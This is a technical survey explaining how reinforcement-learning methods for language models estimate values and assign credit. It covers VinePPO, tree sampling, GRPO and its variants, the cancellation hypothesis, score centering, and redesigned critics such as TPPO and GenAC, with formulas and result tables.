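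Chen, Dong and colleagues found much the same in *Hista and Numca* (2026), in a test that held the policy fixed. They trained a critic on responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with averages over 20 continuations. On problems the critic had not seen, its mean absolute error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt. The critic's predictions were almost identical to that average.

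### Sampling only where values change

One way to reduce computation is to estimate values at fewer points. VinePPO samples continuations at nearly every line or phrase, including places where the next words are almost certain. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the policy's uncertainty to choose where to estimate values. It marks every token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint and starts a new segment after every five cutpoints.

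The program then samples nine continuations from each segment boundary to estimate the value there. It assigns the segment's advantage only to the cutpoints, assuming that nearly certain tokens contributed little to the change in value. With RhoMath on GSM8K, this method was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Placing a boundary after every two cutpoints worked only slightly better than after every five, but placing one after every 100 worked much worse.

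Much of the gain over GRPO came from choosing which tokens to train on:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% |
| GRPO, training only on cutpoints | 53.6% |
| Segment values, training on all tokens | 55.0% |
| Segment values, training only on cutpoints | 56.7% |

Restricting GRPO to the cutpoints recovers about 8 of the 11 points between the first and last rows without estimating any intermediate values. Adding segment values contributes about 3 more.

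### Sharing continuations in a tree

Generating VinePPO's extra continuations takes as much compute as generating any other text, but the policy never trains on them. Sampling responses as a tree avoids this waste. In Guo and colleagues' version for long solutions, the policy writes six different openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, producing 216 complete responses. The value of a branch is the average reward of the responses that grow from it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the six branches with the same parent.

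The tree requires fewer generated tokens because responses share their beginnings. If each response has 2,000 tokens, the tree requires 3,600 + 21,600 + 172,800 = 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate responses. The accuracy of the estimates varies with depth. An opening's value is an average over 36 responses, a middle segment's is an average over six, and a final segment's is the reward of a single response. The 36 responses contain less information than 36 independent continuations would, because groups of six share a middle segment.

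Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with this tree and compared it with GRPO on 500 MATH problems:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The lead is large under a tight token limit but almost disappears as the limit loosens, so training with the tree seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens. Neither method trained on responses longer than 4,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the tree would perform with longer ones.

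Other methods make smaller trees or branch at chosen points. *TreeRL* (2025) adds two advantages for each step: the step's value minus its parent's value, and the step's value minus the average for the whole tree. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) starts with four responses per prompt, finds the highest-scoring branching point in each, and samples two new endings from there, giving 12 scored responses per prompt. The software reuses stored computation for the shared text.

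Small trees give noisy averages, so *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines comparisons within each tree with comparisons across all the trees for the same prompt.

### Reusing ordinary responses

Another approach estimates intermediate values from the responses that training already produces. *LEAF* (2026) samples a normal group of complete responses, finds those that share exactly the same prefix, and averages their rewards. It discards any prefix that occurs only once. Long responses usually diverge early, so these matches mostly help with the early tokens.

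Chen and colleagues pool responses that are similar but not identical. Their simpler method, Numca, represents a partial solution by the numbers that have appeared in it. Two solutions that have reached 12 and then 48 count as the same state, even if their wording differs. The state's value is the average reward of all the responses that reached it. This restores the benefit of pooling, which a tree of exact prefixes lacks, but it introduces bias whenever solutions with the same numbers have different chances of success.

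Rare states are also a problem. If only one response reaches a particular set of numbers, its own reward becomes its baseline, so the policy learns nothing from those tokens.

The more general method, Hista, compares partial responses using the language model's internal representations. It compresses each partial response's representations into a shorter sequence and finds the most similar partial responses to the same prompt. It then estimates the value as a weighted average of their final rewards, with weights inversely proportional to distance. Neither method requires extra generation or another trained network.

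The table gives the mean absolute errors for a 3-billion-parameter model, again measured against averages over 20 continuations. The group average, critic, Numca and Hista each used 40 responses per prompt.

| Estimate | Number-heavy mathematics | General mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
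| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Hista is about as accurate as sampling two fresh continuations from every prefix, and sampling three is more accurate in every subject. Among the methods that need little compute, Numca is the most accurate only where solutions contain many numbers. The reference values are noisy because they are estimated from 20 continuations. When the true value p is 0.5, even an exact prediction would differ from the reference by 0.09 on average.

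Training improved less than the gains in accuracy might suggest. Adding Hista to DAPO raised the average score on eight mathematics tests by 0.5 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Among the newer Qwen3 models, three improved by 1.3 to 2.3 points, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 0.4. Hista also gave no benefit with GSPO, which treats the whole response as one action.

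### When sampling costs too much

The amount of extra text rises quickly with the number of steps. If a response has T steps of equal length and the program samples K continuations before each, the extra text amounts to about K(T + 1)/2 full responses. With nine continuations, a solution with eight steps requires about 40 extra responses. This is practical for VinePPO because the responses are short and the software generates many continuations in parallel. Guo and colleagues considered the method impractical for long reasoning and left it out of their long-reasoning experiments.

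Sampling continuations takes far more computation for agents that use tools over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software-engineering setup in which an episode averages about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Sampling nine continuations before every turn would add the equivalent of about 290 episodes, or 38 million tokens, for each training episode. Running the tool calls would add more time.

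*ProAct* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds per agent step, and judged it too slow to sample continuations from. It instead estimated values from continuations in which a program chose actions at random. These continuations are fast to generate, but they estimate the value of random play. A position from which the model would usually succeed can therefore receive a very low estimate if success requires several deliberate moves.

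An agent's environment must also return to its earlier state, and recent systems do this with much less time and storage. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the complete file system of a software-engineering agent's virtual machine after every turn, storing only what changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves files and memory within milliseconds while the model generates its next output. But *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) warns that a restored environment may still behave differently if it depends on outside services. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

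Even when restoring a state takes little compute, generating each continuation still takes compute, so agent methods sample selectively. *SPROUT* branches only when all the initial attempts at a task have failed. The model is given the failed attempts and the checker's feedback, selects a restart point, and generates a new first turn from there. Continuations after that turn can be used to estimate its action value, but not the value of the restart state under the ordinary policy, because that policy would have generated the turn without the feedback. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids extra episodes by merging identical states from different attempts and using those attempts to estimate the chance of success from each state.

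Sampling also fails when success is very rare. Suppose a task has 20 decisions, the policy gets each one right with probability 0.7, and any mistake causes failure. The chance of success from the start is 0.0008, so the program needs about 1,250 continuations on average to get one success. With nine continuations, it will almost always estimate a value of zero both before and after a good first decision, and so give that decision no credit. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that the number of continuations needed grows as the reciprocal of the success probability, and that branching in a tree doesn't remove this problem.

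Bootstrapping can help here because it need not wait for a complete success. *The Variance of Thought* predicts that critics trained on the logarithm of the success probability will do best on long tasks. Wang and colleagues also work on better critics, which need no additional continuations.

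## Replacing the critic with group averages

Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, but a program can instead sample several complete responses to one prompt and train on all of them. Their average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of V(prompt), which can serve as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this approach as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it became the standard alternative to PPO for training reasoning models.

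### Three versions of the group baseline

Suppose the policy writes K responses to a prompt and they earn rewards R₁ to R_K, with mean R̄. Three common methods compute the advantage of response i as follows:

RLOO: Âᵢ = Rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the mean of the other K − 1 rewards

Dr. GRPO: Âᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

GRPO: Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / std(R₁, …, R_K)

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out, after REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used it to train language models on human preferences. It leaves out the response's own reward because a baseline must be independent of the response it applies to. Dr. GRPO, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, breaks this rule, but the only effect is a constant factor. Since R̄ = (Rᵢ + (K − 1)bᵢ)/K,

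Rᵢ − R̄ = ((K − 1)/K) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. In a group of eight with three successes, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484:

| Method | Each of the 3 successes | Each of the 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.714 | −0.429 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 |

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is largest when half the responses succeed, so the division gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. With GRPO, the absolute advantages in a group with one success in eight sum to 66 percent of the sum for a group with four successes. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, they sum to 44 percent.

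The division also changes the training objective. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the success rate p instead of p itself. For large groups, the division multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent therefore increases this objective about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent.

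Liu and colleagues consider dividing by the group's standard deviation a source of bias and remove the step. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) defend the division as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt, and prove that it can speed up convergence. In their tests with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the results of the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

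GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. A failed response of 1,000 tokens therefore gets one-tenth the penalty per token of a failed 100-token response, which favours long failures. Liu and colleagues removed this division too and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect test responses much shorter. Liu and colleagues found the same fault in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, so it isn't specific to group baselines.

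### One value for the whole response

A group average estimates the value of the prompt and of no later prefix, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. This still gives the right update on average. Take token a at prefix s. Averaged over the continuations that follow it, the weight R − V(prompt) equals

Q(s, a) − V(prompt) = Adv(s, a) + [V(s) − V(prompt)]

The term in brackets depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline and its contribution averages to zero.

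Replacing the critic with a group average adds noise, which grows as the value of the prefix moves away from that of the prompt. Suppose the prompt has a value of 0.55 and the response has reached a prefix with a value of 0.95. With the group baseline, the next token gets a weight of +0.45 if the response succeeds and −0.55 if it fails, whereas an exact critic would give +0.05 and −0.95. The mean squared weight is 0.21 with the group baseline and 0.05 with the critic.

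*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a further problem. In small groups whose rewards are not all equal, the estimated advantage tends to be too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. With K = 8 and a success rate of 0.1, the mean reward in such groups averages 0.18, because this average excludes the many groups with no successes. The RLOO update is still unbiased over all groups.

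### Why the prompt's value is often enough

One reason is that a modest number of responses estimates V(prompt) well enough. Zhou and colleagues prove that as groups grow, GRPO performs as well as an oracle that knows the true value. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient for B prompts with K responses each:

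error = c₁/B + c₂/(BK) + c₃/(BK(K − 1))

The first term comes from differences between prompts. The second is the noise that would remain if V(prompt) were known exactly, and the third is the noise added by estimating it from the other responses. If successes and failures have gradients of similar size, c₂ and c₃ are roughly equal, so the third term is about 1/(K − 1) times the second, or 14 percent of it for K = 8 and less than 2 percent for K = 64.

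A critic that predicted only V(prompt) would therefore add little. But this analysis treats the whole response as one action, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a critic that is accurate at later prefixes.

The formula also gives the best group size when the total number of responses is fixed. Larger groups estimate the baseline better but leave room for fewer prompts, and the two effects balance at

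K* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

If c₃ is 100 times c₁, the best group size is 11 responses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best size depends only on the model and the data. Gong and colleagues found that the best size also changed during training, so their program re-estimates it about every 50 steps. This approach worked better than fixed group sizes and took only slightly longer.

Ahmadian and colleagues give another reason: updates to a pretrained model are less noisy than in other uses of reinforcement learning, because the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In their PPO experiments, reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1, the setting where the critic serves only as a baseline. RLOO beat PPO with every model and dataset they tried. These tests covered chat replies and summaries, and predate the critic improvements that long reasoning required.

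### The cancellation hypothesis

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (May 2026) offers a more detailed explanation. The researchers recorded the log-probability of every token before and after one GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens became less likely when their response had a positive advantage, or more likely when it had a negative one. Successful and failed responses had almost the same shares of tokens that became more likely and less likely. This pattern largely disappeared when the update used only successful responses.

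The explanation is that all tokens share the model's parameters, so training on one token also changes the probability of others. For a small update, the log-probability of token j changes by about

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) Σₖ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch and Aₖ is the advantage of the response that contains token k. The vector gⱼ is the direction in parameter space that makes token j more likely, so the inner product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ measures how much reinforcing token k also makes token j more likely.

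In an analysis of the output layer, this coupling was strong mainly between copies of the same token when the model had given both a low probability. The inner product for two copies contains the factor (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), which is 0.49 when both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99.

The group of eight shows how this could assign credit, assuming that all copies of an uncertain token influence each other equally. If the token occurs once in every response, its total weight under Dr. GRPO is 3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0, so the updates cancel. If it occurs once in each of the three successes and once in one failure, the total is 1.875 − 0.375 = +1.5, and the token becomes more likely even in the failed response. The hypothesis is that this process leaves a token-level signal even though each response has only one advantage.

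#### Evidence for cancellation

To test the coupling, the researchers left selected tokens out of an update and measured the effect on another token's probability. Randomly chosen tokens had raised that probability 50 percent of the time, and low-probability copies of the same token had raised it 75 percent of the time. When only one of the two conditions held, the figures were 66 and 43 percent. The test used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, hardly depends on the size of the gradient. The effect may therefore be stronger or weaker in ordinary training.

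Another experiment compared a normal update with one that used only the successful responses from the same batch. The update using only successful responses mostly reinforced formatting and template tokens, while the normal update put more weight on words central to the reasoning.

The most direct test asked whether the tokens that became more likely were also more valuable. The researchers sampled 256 continuations before and after each selected token and estimated how much better it was than the alternatives:

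(average reward after the token − average reward before it) / (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. Tokens that the update had made more likely had higher average values than those it had made less likely, in both successful and failed responses. The gap grew with the batch size and the number of responses per prompt. It shrank or even reversed when nearly all the rewards were the same.

The gap is only a few thousandths, but the advantages of single tokens are also tiny. Measurement noise is a larger problem than the size of the gap. For values near 0.5, the difference between two averages of 256 continuations has a standard error of 0.044, so distinguishing a gap of 0.001 from zero takes roughly 16,000 tokens of each kind. The experiment supports a statistical tendency but doesn't show that the update gives most tokens the right credit.

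The researchers also made two changes to how the program forms batches. Many programs split a batch at random into smaller ones and update the policy after each, which can separate the responses to one prompt. The researchers kept these responses together and had the program wait until a batch contained enough successes and failures. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Groups kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
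|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

The largest gain is on the model whose ordinary GRPO run collapsed, so much of that gain may come from avoiding the collapse. Because balancing discards some responses, an update may also require more generated text.

#### How much the hypothesis explains

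Much of this follows from ordinary policy-gradient theory. Han and Hu show that the policy gradient is the covariance between a response's reward and its score (the gradient of its log-probability). Anything equally common in successes and failures therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. With unlimited responses, the sum in the coupling formula would depend only on the true policy gradient, not on which responses happened to be sampled.

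The comparison with successful responses alone has a similar explanation. Without division by the standard deviation, training on the successes for any one prompt gives the same average direction as training on the whole group. The extra reinforcement of formatting tokens is therefore probably noise that comes from a limited batch and that the failed responses help remove.

Cancellation describes how a group baseline reduces token-level noise, but it does not replace a critic. The coupling between updates also depends on how the network represents the context. For example, if a minus sign is correct in one equation and wrong in another, the two updates will interfere when the network represents both contexts similarly.

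### What baselines leave uncorrected

Han and Hu also show that RLOO is the standard unbiased estimate of this covariance, and that Dr. GRPO is the same estimate multiplied by (K − 1)/K. But the mean reward is not generally the baseline with the least noise. That baseline is

b* = E[R ‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

where s is the score. Longer responses tend to have larger scores. If they also earn higher rewards, the best baseline is above the mean.

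A more serious problem arises when the software that generates the responses (the sampler) computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the policy (the trainer). Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that, without a correction, the average update at each prefix then has two parts:

average update = E[Â] s̄ + Cov(Â, s)

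Here s is the score of the next token and s̄ is its average under the sampler. The covariance is the useful signal. The other part, called drift, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Group averages do not remove drift, because the advantages average to zero over all responses to a prompt but not at each prefix. Suppose two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 under the trainer and 0.62 and 0.38 under the sampler. With the log-odds parameter from the first section, the tokens' scores are +0.4 and −0.6, so their average under the sampler is s̄ = 0.62 × 0.4 − 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.02. If this prefix has a value of 0.75 and the prompt has a value of 0.55, the drift is 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. This drift pushes the trainer towards the sampler even if the choice of token does not affect the reward. The sampler then receives the trainer's updated parameters, and the error can build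 up from step to step.

An exact value at every prefix would make the expected advantage E[Â] zero and remove the drift. Score centering removes the drift without a critic by subtracting the mean score s̄ from the score. Calculating s̄ exactly requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would take up about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest, which adds less than 1 percent to the training time.

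The usual correction, weighting samples by probability ratios, is called importance sampling. Han and Hu prove that the need for score centering depends on how the program applies the ratio:

- With one ratio for the whole response, score centering makes no difference once the program subtracts the group mean, even if the program limits the ratio.
- With a separate, limited ratio for each token, leaving out score centering generally biases the update.

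In the first case, the average score is the same for every response to the prompt and the advantages sum to zero, so the average score cancels. In the second case, the average score varies with the prefixes in each response. But a single ratio for the whole response can be extremely noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more likely under the trainer, the ratio is about 21,000.

Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base by reducing the numerical precision of the sampler. With a mild reduction, even uncorrected training was stable. With the most severe reduction, score centering reached 30 percent training accuracy, compared with 12 percent for importance sampling with capped ratios and less than 5 percent for every other method. On a smaller model whose sampler was updated only every 64 steps, combining score centering with importance sampling worked best. Both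 conditions were deliberately extreme, so the results are better evidence of the cause of instability than of typical gains.

### What each approach costs

Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. Group methods remove the critic and the work of training and tuning it.

Group methods require several responses to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, so a batch of 1,024 responses would cover only 16 prompts, whereas training with a critic could use a different prompt for each response.

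Some of these responses also teach the policy nothing. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. With a success rate of p, this happens with probability pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ:

| Success rate | Equal rewards, K = 8 | Equal rewards, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 53% |

Some programs discard groups in which every response gets the same reward and sample new prompts, which takes more computation. A critic can still produce an update from these groups. For example, if it predicts 0.1 for a hard prompt and every response fails with a reward of 0, each response has an advantage of −0.1 at its start.

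The program must also wait for the slowest response in a group before it can compute the mean. Marek and Ryabinin note that some coding agents finish in minutes and others take hours or days. If 5 percent of attempts are very slow, 34 percent of groups of eight and 96 percent of groups of 64 contain at least one slow attempt. Methods that use one response per task, such as SAO, avoid this wait.

Group methods suit short mathematics problems, because responses take little compute to generate and finish at similar times. A critic is more attractive for long agent tasks, at least with the smaller batches in Wei and colleagues' comparison. BPCO had mixed results against group methods, so a critic's extra information doesn't always justify training one.

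## Critics redesigned for language models

The usual critic is a copy of the language model with one extra output. It reads the same text as the policy, does a fixed amount of computation for each prefix and outputs a single number. Recent work changes the form of the output, the computation behind it, the text the critic reads and the critic's size.

### Sorting returns into bins

*Start Classifying* (2026) turns value prediction into classification. Its critic divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and gives each bin a probability. The predicted value is the average of the bin centres zᵢ, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ:

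V(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ

The training program centres a narrow bell curve on each observed return and calculates the share qᵢ of the curve that falls in each bin. Most of the curve falls in two or three bins. The bins extend past 0 and 1 because a curve centred on either number would otherwise lose half its mass. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, instead of the squared error. Researchers had already used this technique, called HL-Gauss, in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

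With rewards of 0 and 1, the critic's ideal output for the prompt in the A/B example puts 55 percent of the probability near 1 and 45 percent near 0. This distribution contains no more information than the number 0.55, and PPO receives only the average. A critic trained on squared error would also reach 0.55 with enough data, so any benefit must come from easier learning.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on five mathematics competitions, with 256 attempts at each problem. The table includes three other classification critics. The first predicts only success or failure. The other two use the 101 bins without the bell curve. One puts the target in the nearest bin, and the other splits it between the two nearest bins so that the average equals the return.

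| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| PPO, success or failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| PPO, nearest bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| PPO, two nearest bins | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| PPO, bell curve | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DAPO (no critic) | 16.0% | 42.3% |

The bell-curve target raised PPO's accuracy by 2.9 points, but the differences among the classification critics are hard to interpret. Returns of 0 and 1 lie almost at the centres of two bins, so a target split between two bins still has about 92 percent of its mass in the nearest one. The critic trained on split targets therefore had nearly the same training signal as the critic trained on the nearest bin alone, yet their accuracy differs by 2.7 points. Chance differences between runs may be about as large as the main result.

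The same change also improved on PPO in three other comparisons, by 1.9 points on the mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, 1.7 points on mathematics with a code tool and 2.2 points on questions that require a search engine. The extra outputs add almost no overhead to training.

*Start Classifying* attributes the gains to better calibration, meaning that the critic's predicted chances of success are closer to the real ones. It compares the new critic with an ordinary one on 7,680 prefixes of competition solutions, using 256 continuations of each prefix to estimate its real chance of success. The new critic's Brier score (a mean squared error for probabilities) was 19 percent lower. The improvement was largest on prefixes that would probably fail, where the ordinary critic was much too optimistic.

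The ordinary critic's optimism also lowered the advantages, which averaged −0.60 for failed responses and +0.23 for successful ones, compared with −0.47 and +0.46 under the new critic. Since each advantage is the reward minus the prediction, the ordinary critic predicted 0.60 on average for failures and 0.77 for successes, while the new one predicted 0.47 and 0.54. The new critic's average prediction was more accurate, but its predictions differed less between successes and failures. An exact critic gives rare successes large advantages and common failures small ones, so equal advantages are not a goal in themselves.

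### Adding up changes in log-odds

TPPO, published in October 2026, changes what the critic outputs at each token. Wang and colleagues start from the earlier rule that each token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio of two probabilities. To derive it from Bayes' theorem, write P(a | success) for the probability that the next token is a among continuations of prefix s that succeed, and P(a | failure) for the same probability among those that fail. Then

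V(s + a) = V(s) · P(a | success) / π(a | s)

1 − V(s + a) = (1 − V(s)) · P(a | failure) / π(a | s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels π(a | s) and leaves the odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

logit V(s + a) = logit V(s) + log [ P(a | success) / P(a | failure) ]

where logit V = log(V / (1 − V)). The table applies this to both tokens of the A/B example, starting from the prompt's value of 0.55.

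| Token | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds before | Change | Log-odds after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.45 | 0.20 | +0.90 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.20 | −1.30 | −1.10 | 0.25 |

TPPO's critic has the same structure. Its output f at the prompt is the starting log-odds, and its output at each later prefix is a change. The predicted value is

V(sₜ) = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ) )

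where σ, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, converts log-odds back into a probability. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios, so training compares only the resulting values with the final reward R, using the cross-entropy loss

−R log V(sₜ) − (1 − R) log(1 − V(sₜ))

Each output of the critic affects every later prediction, so its gradient is the sum of V − R over all prefixes from that point to the end, divided by the response length. An output of zero leaves the value unchanged, which suits responses in which most tokens matter little.

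Small constant errors build up in the sum. An error of 0.001 per token adds 1 to the log-odds after 1,000 tokens, which turns a true value of 0.50 into a prediction of 0.73. This may be why the critic's error on competition problems grew towards the end of the response, although it stayed below the ordinary critic's error throughout.

Wang and colleagues trained two base models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

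| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. With one response per prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 7.5 points. Other results varied more. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, TPPO beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9. The largest programming gain over PPO was on LiveCodeBench, from 57.6 to 73.1 percent, but part of that gain reflects PPO having lowered the model's score from its initial 61.9 percent.

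### Large training gains from a barely better critic

To isolate the effect of the new output, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained several critics on its responses. They estimated the value at nine points in each response, using 128 continuations per point, and checked how often each critic correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall from one point to the next. TPPO's critic was right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary critic with the same cross-entropy loss and about 50 percent for guessing.

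Noise in the reference values explains only part of these low scores. With changes smaller than one standard error excluded, the figures were 51.1 and 53.9 percent. TPPO's critic still got the direction wrong almost half the time, so the policy's improvement of 7 or 8 points is surprising.

The difference between the critics was larger during training. PPO's accuracy fell from 50.3 to 45.9 percent, and over the last four checkpoints TPPO's critic was ahead by 3.9 to 6.8 points. Small improvements can also compound over hundreds of updates, because a better update gives the policy and the critic better responses to learn from.

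The sign of TPPO's advantage also agreed with the reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's after the first checkpoint, but this is a weak test of the critics. With a reward of 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives successes a positive advantage and failures a negative one. A critic that makes such predictions is marked wrong mainly when the reference advantage is exactly zero, which happens when all 128 continuations have the same outcome as the original response.

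PPO's policy reached such settled points more often. A rough measure of this is how often the sampled value changed at all between neighbouring points, and the difference between the two policies closely matches the supposed gain in accuracy:

| Policy updates | TPPO's gain in advantage sign accuracy | TPPO's extra share of intervals with a change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
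| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 18.9 points |

The general level of a critic's predictions may matter more than whether they move in the right direction from one position to the next. These experiments used λ = 1, so the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, and a critic can make the advantage less noisy without getting each local change right. TPPO's predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position tested on competition problems.

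Part of the gain also comes from the loss function. Giving the ordinary critic a bounded output and the cross-entropy loss improved PPO, even though it hardly changed how accurately the critic predicted directions for a fixed policy. BPCO's bounded output also stabilized training. TPPO did better still, but it deteriorated early when trained with squared error, so its cumulative output depends on a suitable loss.

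PPO was also a weak baseline here, since GRPO beat it with both models. Li and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8 points over PPO just by training an ordinary critic at fewer positions. The results are good evidence that TPPO trains better policies than this version of PPO, but weaker evidence that it does so by tracking how values change. The method also assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and no discount.

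### Writing an analysis before giving a score

Shan and colleagues suspect that ordinary critics do too little computation. Their method, GenAC (April 2026), uses a critic that writes a short analysis of the partial solution and then scores its chance of success from 0 to 10.

They support this design with an argument from complexity theory. An ordinary critic passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can compute only functions in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The class P contains all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including some that seem to need many steps in sequence. Most theorists believe P is larger than TC⁰.

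Earlier work showed how to turn any problem in P into a decision process whose optimal values encode the problem's answers. If the problem is among the hardest in P, a fixed-depth network cannot compute those values for every input, unless such networks can solve every problem in P. A transformer that can write polynomially many intermediate tokens avoids this limit, because it can solve every problem in P.

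This worst-case argument shows that an ordinary critic cannot compute some value functions as inputs grow, but it doesn't show that the values of mathematics solutions are among them. It concerns exact optimal values, while a critic in PPO needs only approximate values for the current policy. The policy may also have already written much of the necessary reasoning in the prefix. GenAC's own critic can write at most 1,024 tokens, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it either.

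Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes, with reference values estimated from 16 continuations of each prefix. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds. Critics that wrote an analysis had lower errors at every size, improved with size, and varied much less between seeds.

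The complexity argument predicts the flat error, but if the network's design were the only limit, different seeds should end up with similar errors. The variation between seeds suggests that training often fails to find the best predictor the network could represent. A written analysis may help because it uses skills the model already has, whereas an ordinary critic must learn a new output from noisy rewards.

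#### Training the critic to reason

GenAC divides each response into segments of about 120 tokens and asks for a score at each boundary. The critic's prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the policy and a running average of the policy's reward. The program divides the score by 10 to get a value. Training has three stages:

1. The critic imitates analyses that GPT-5 wrote for partial solutions to 12,800 problems.
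2. With the policy fixed, the critic learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward for predicting v when the response earns R is 1 − (R − v)², or zero if it gives no valid score.
3. The critic and the policy train together.

The reward in the second stage encourages accurate predictions. If the true chance of success is p, the critic's expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − v)²

which is highest at v = p. Rounding to the nearest tenth costs at most 0.0025.

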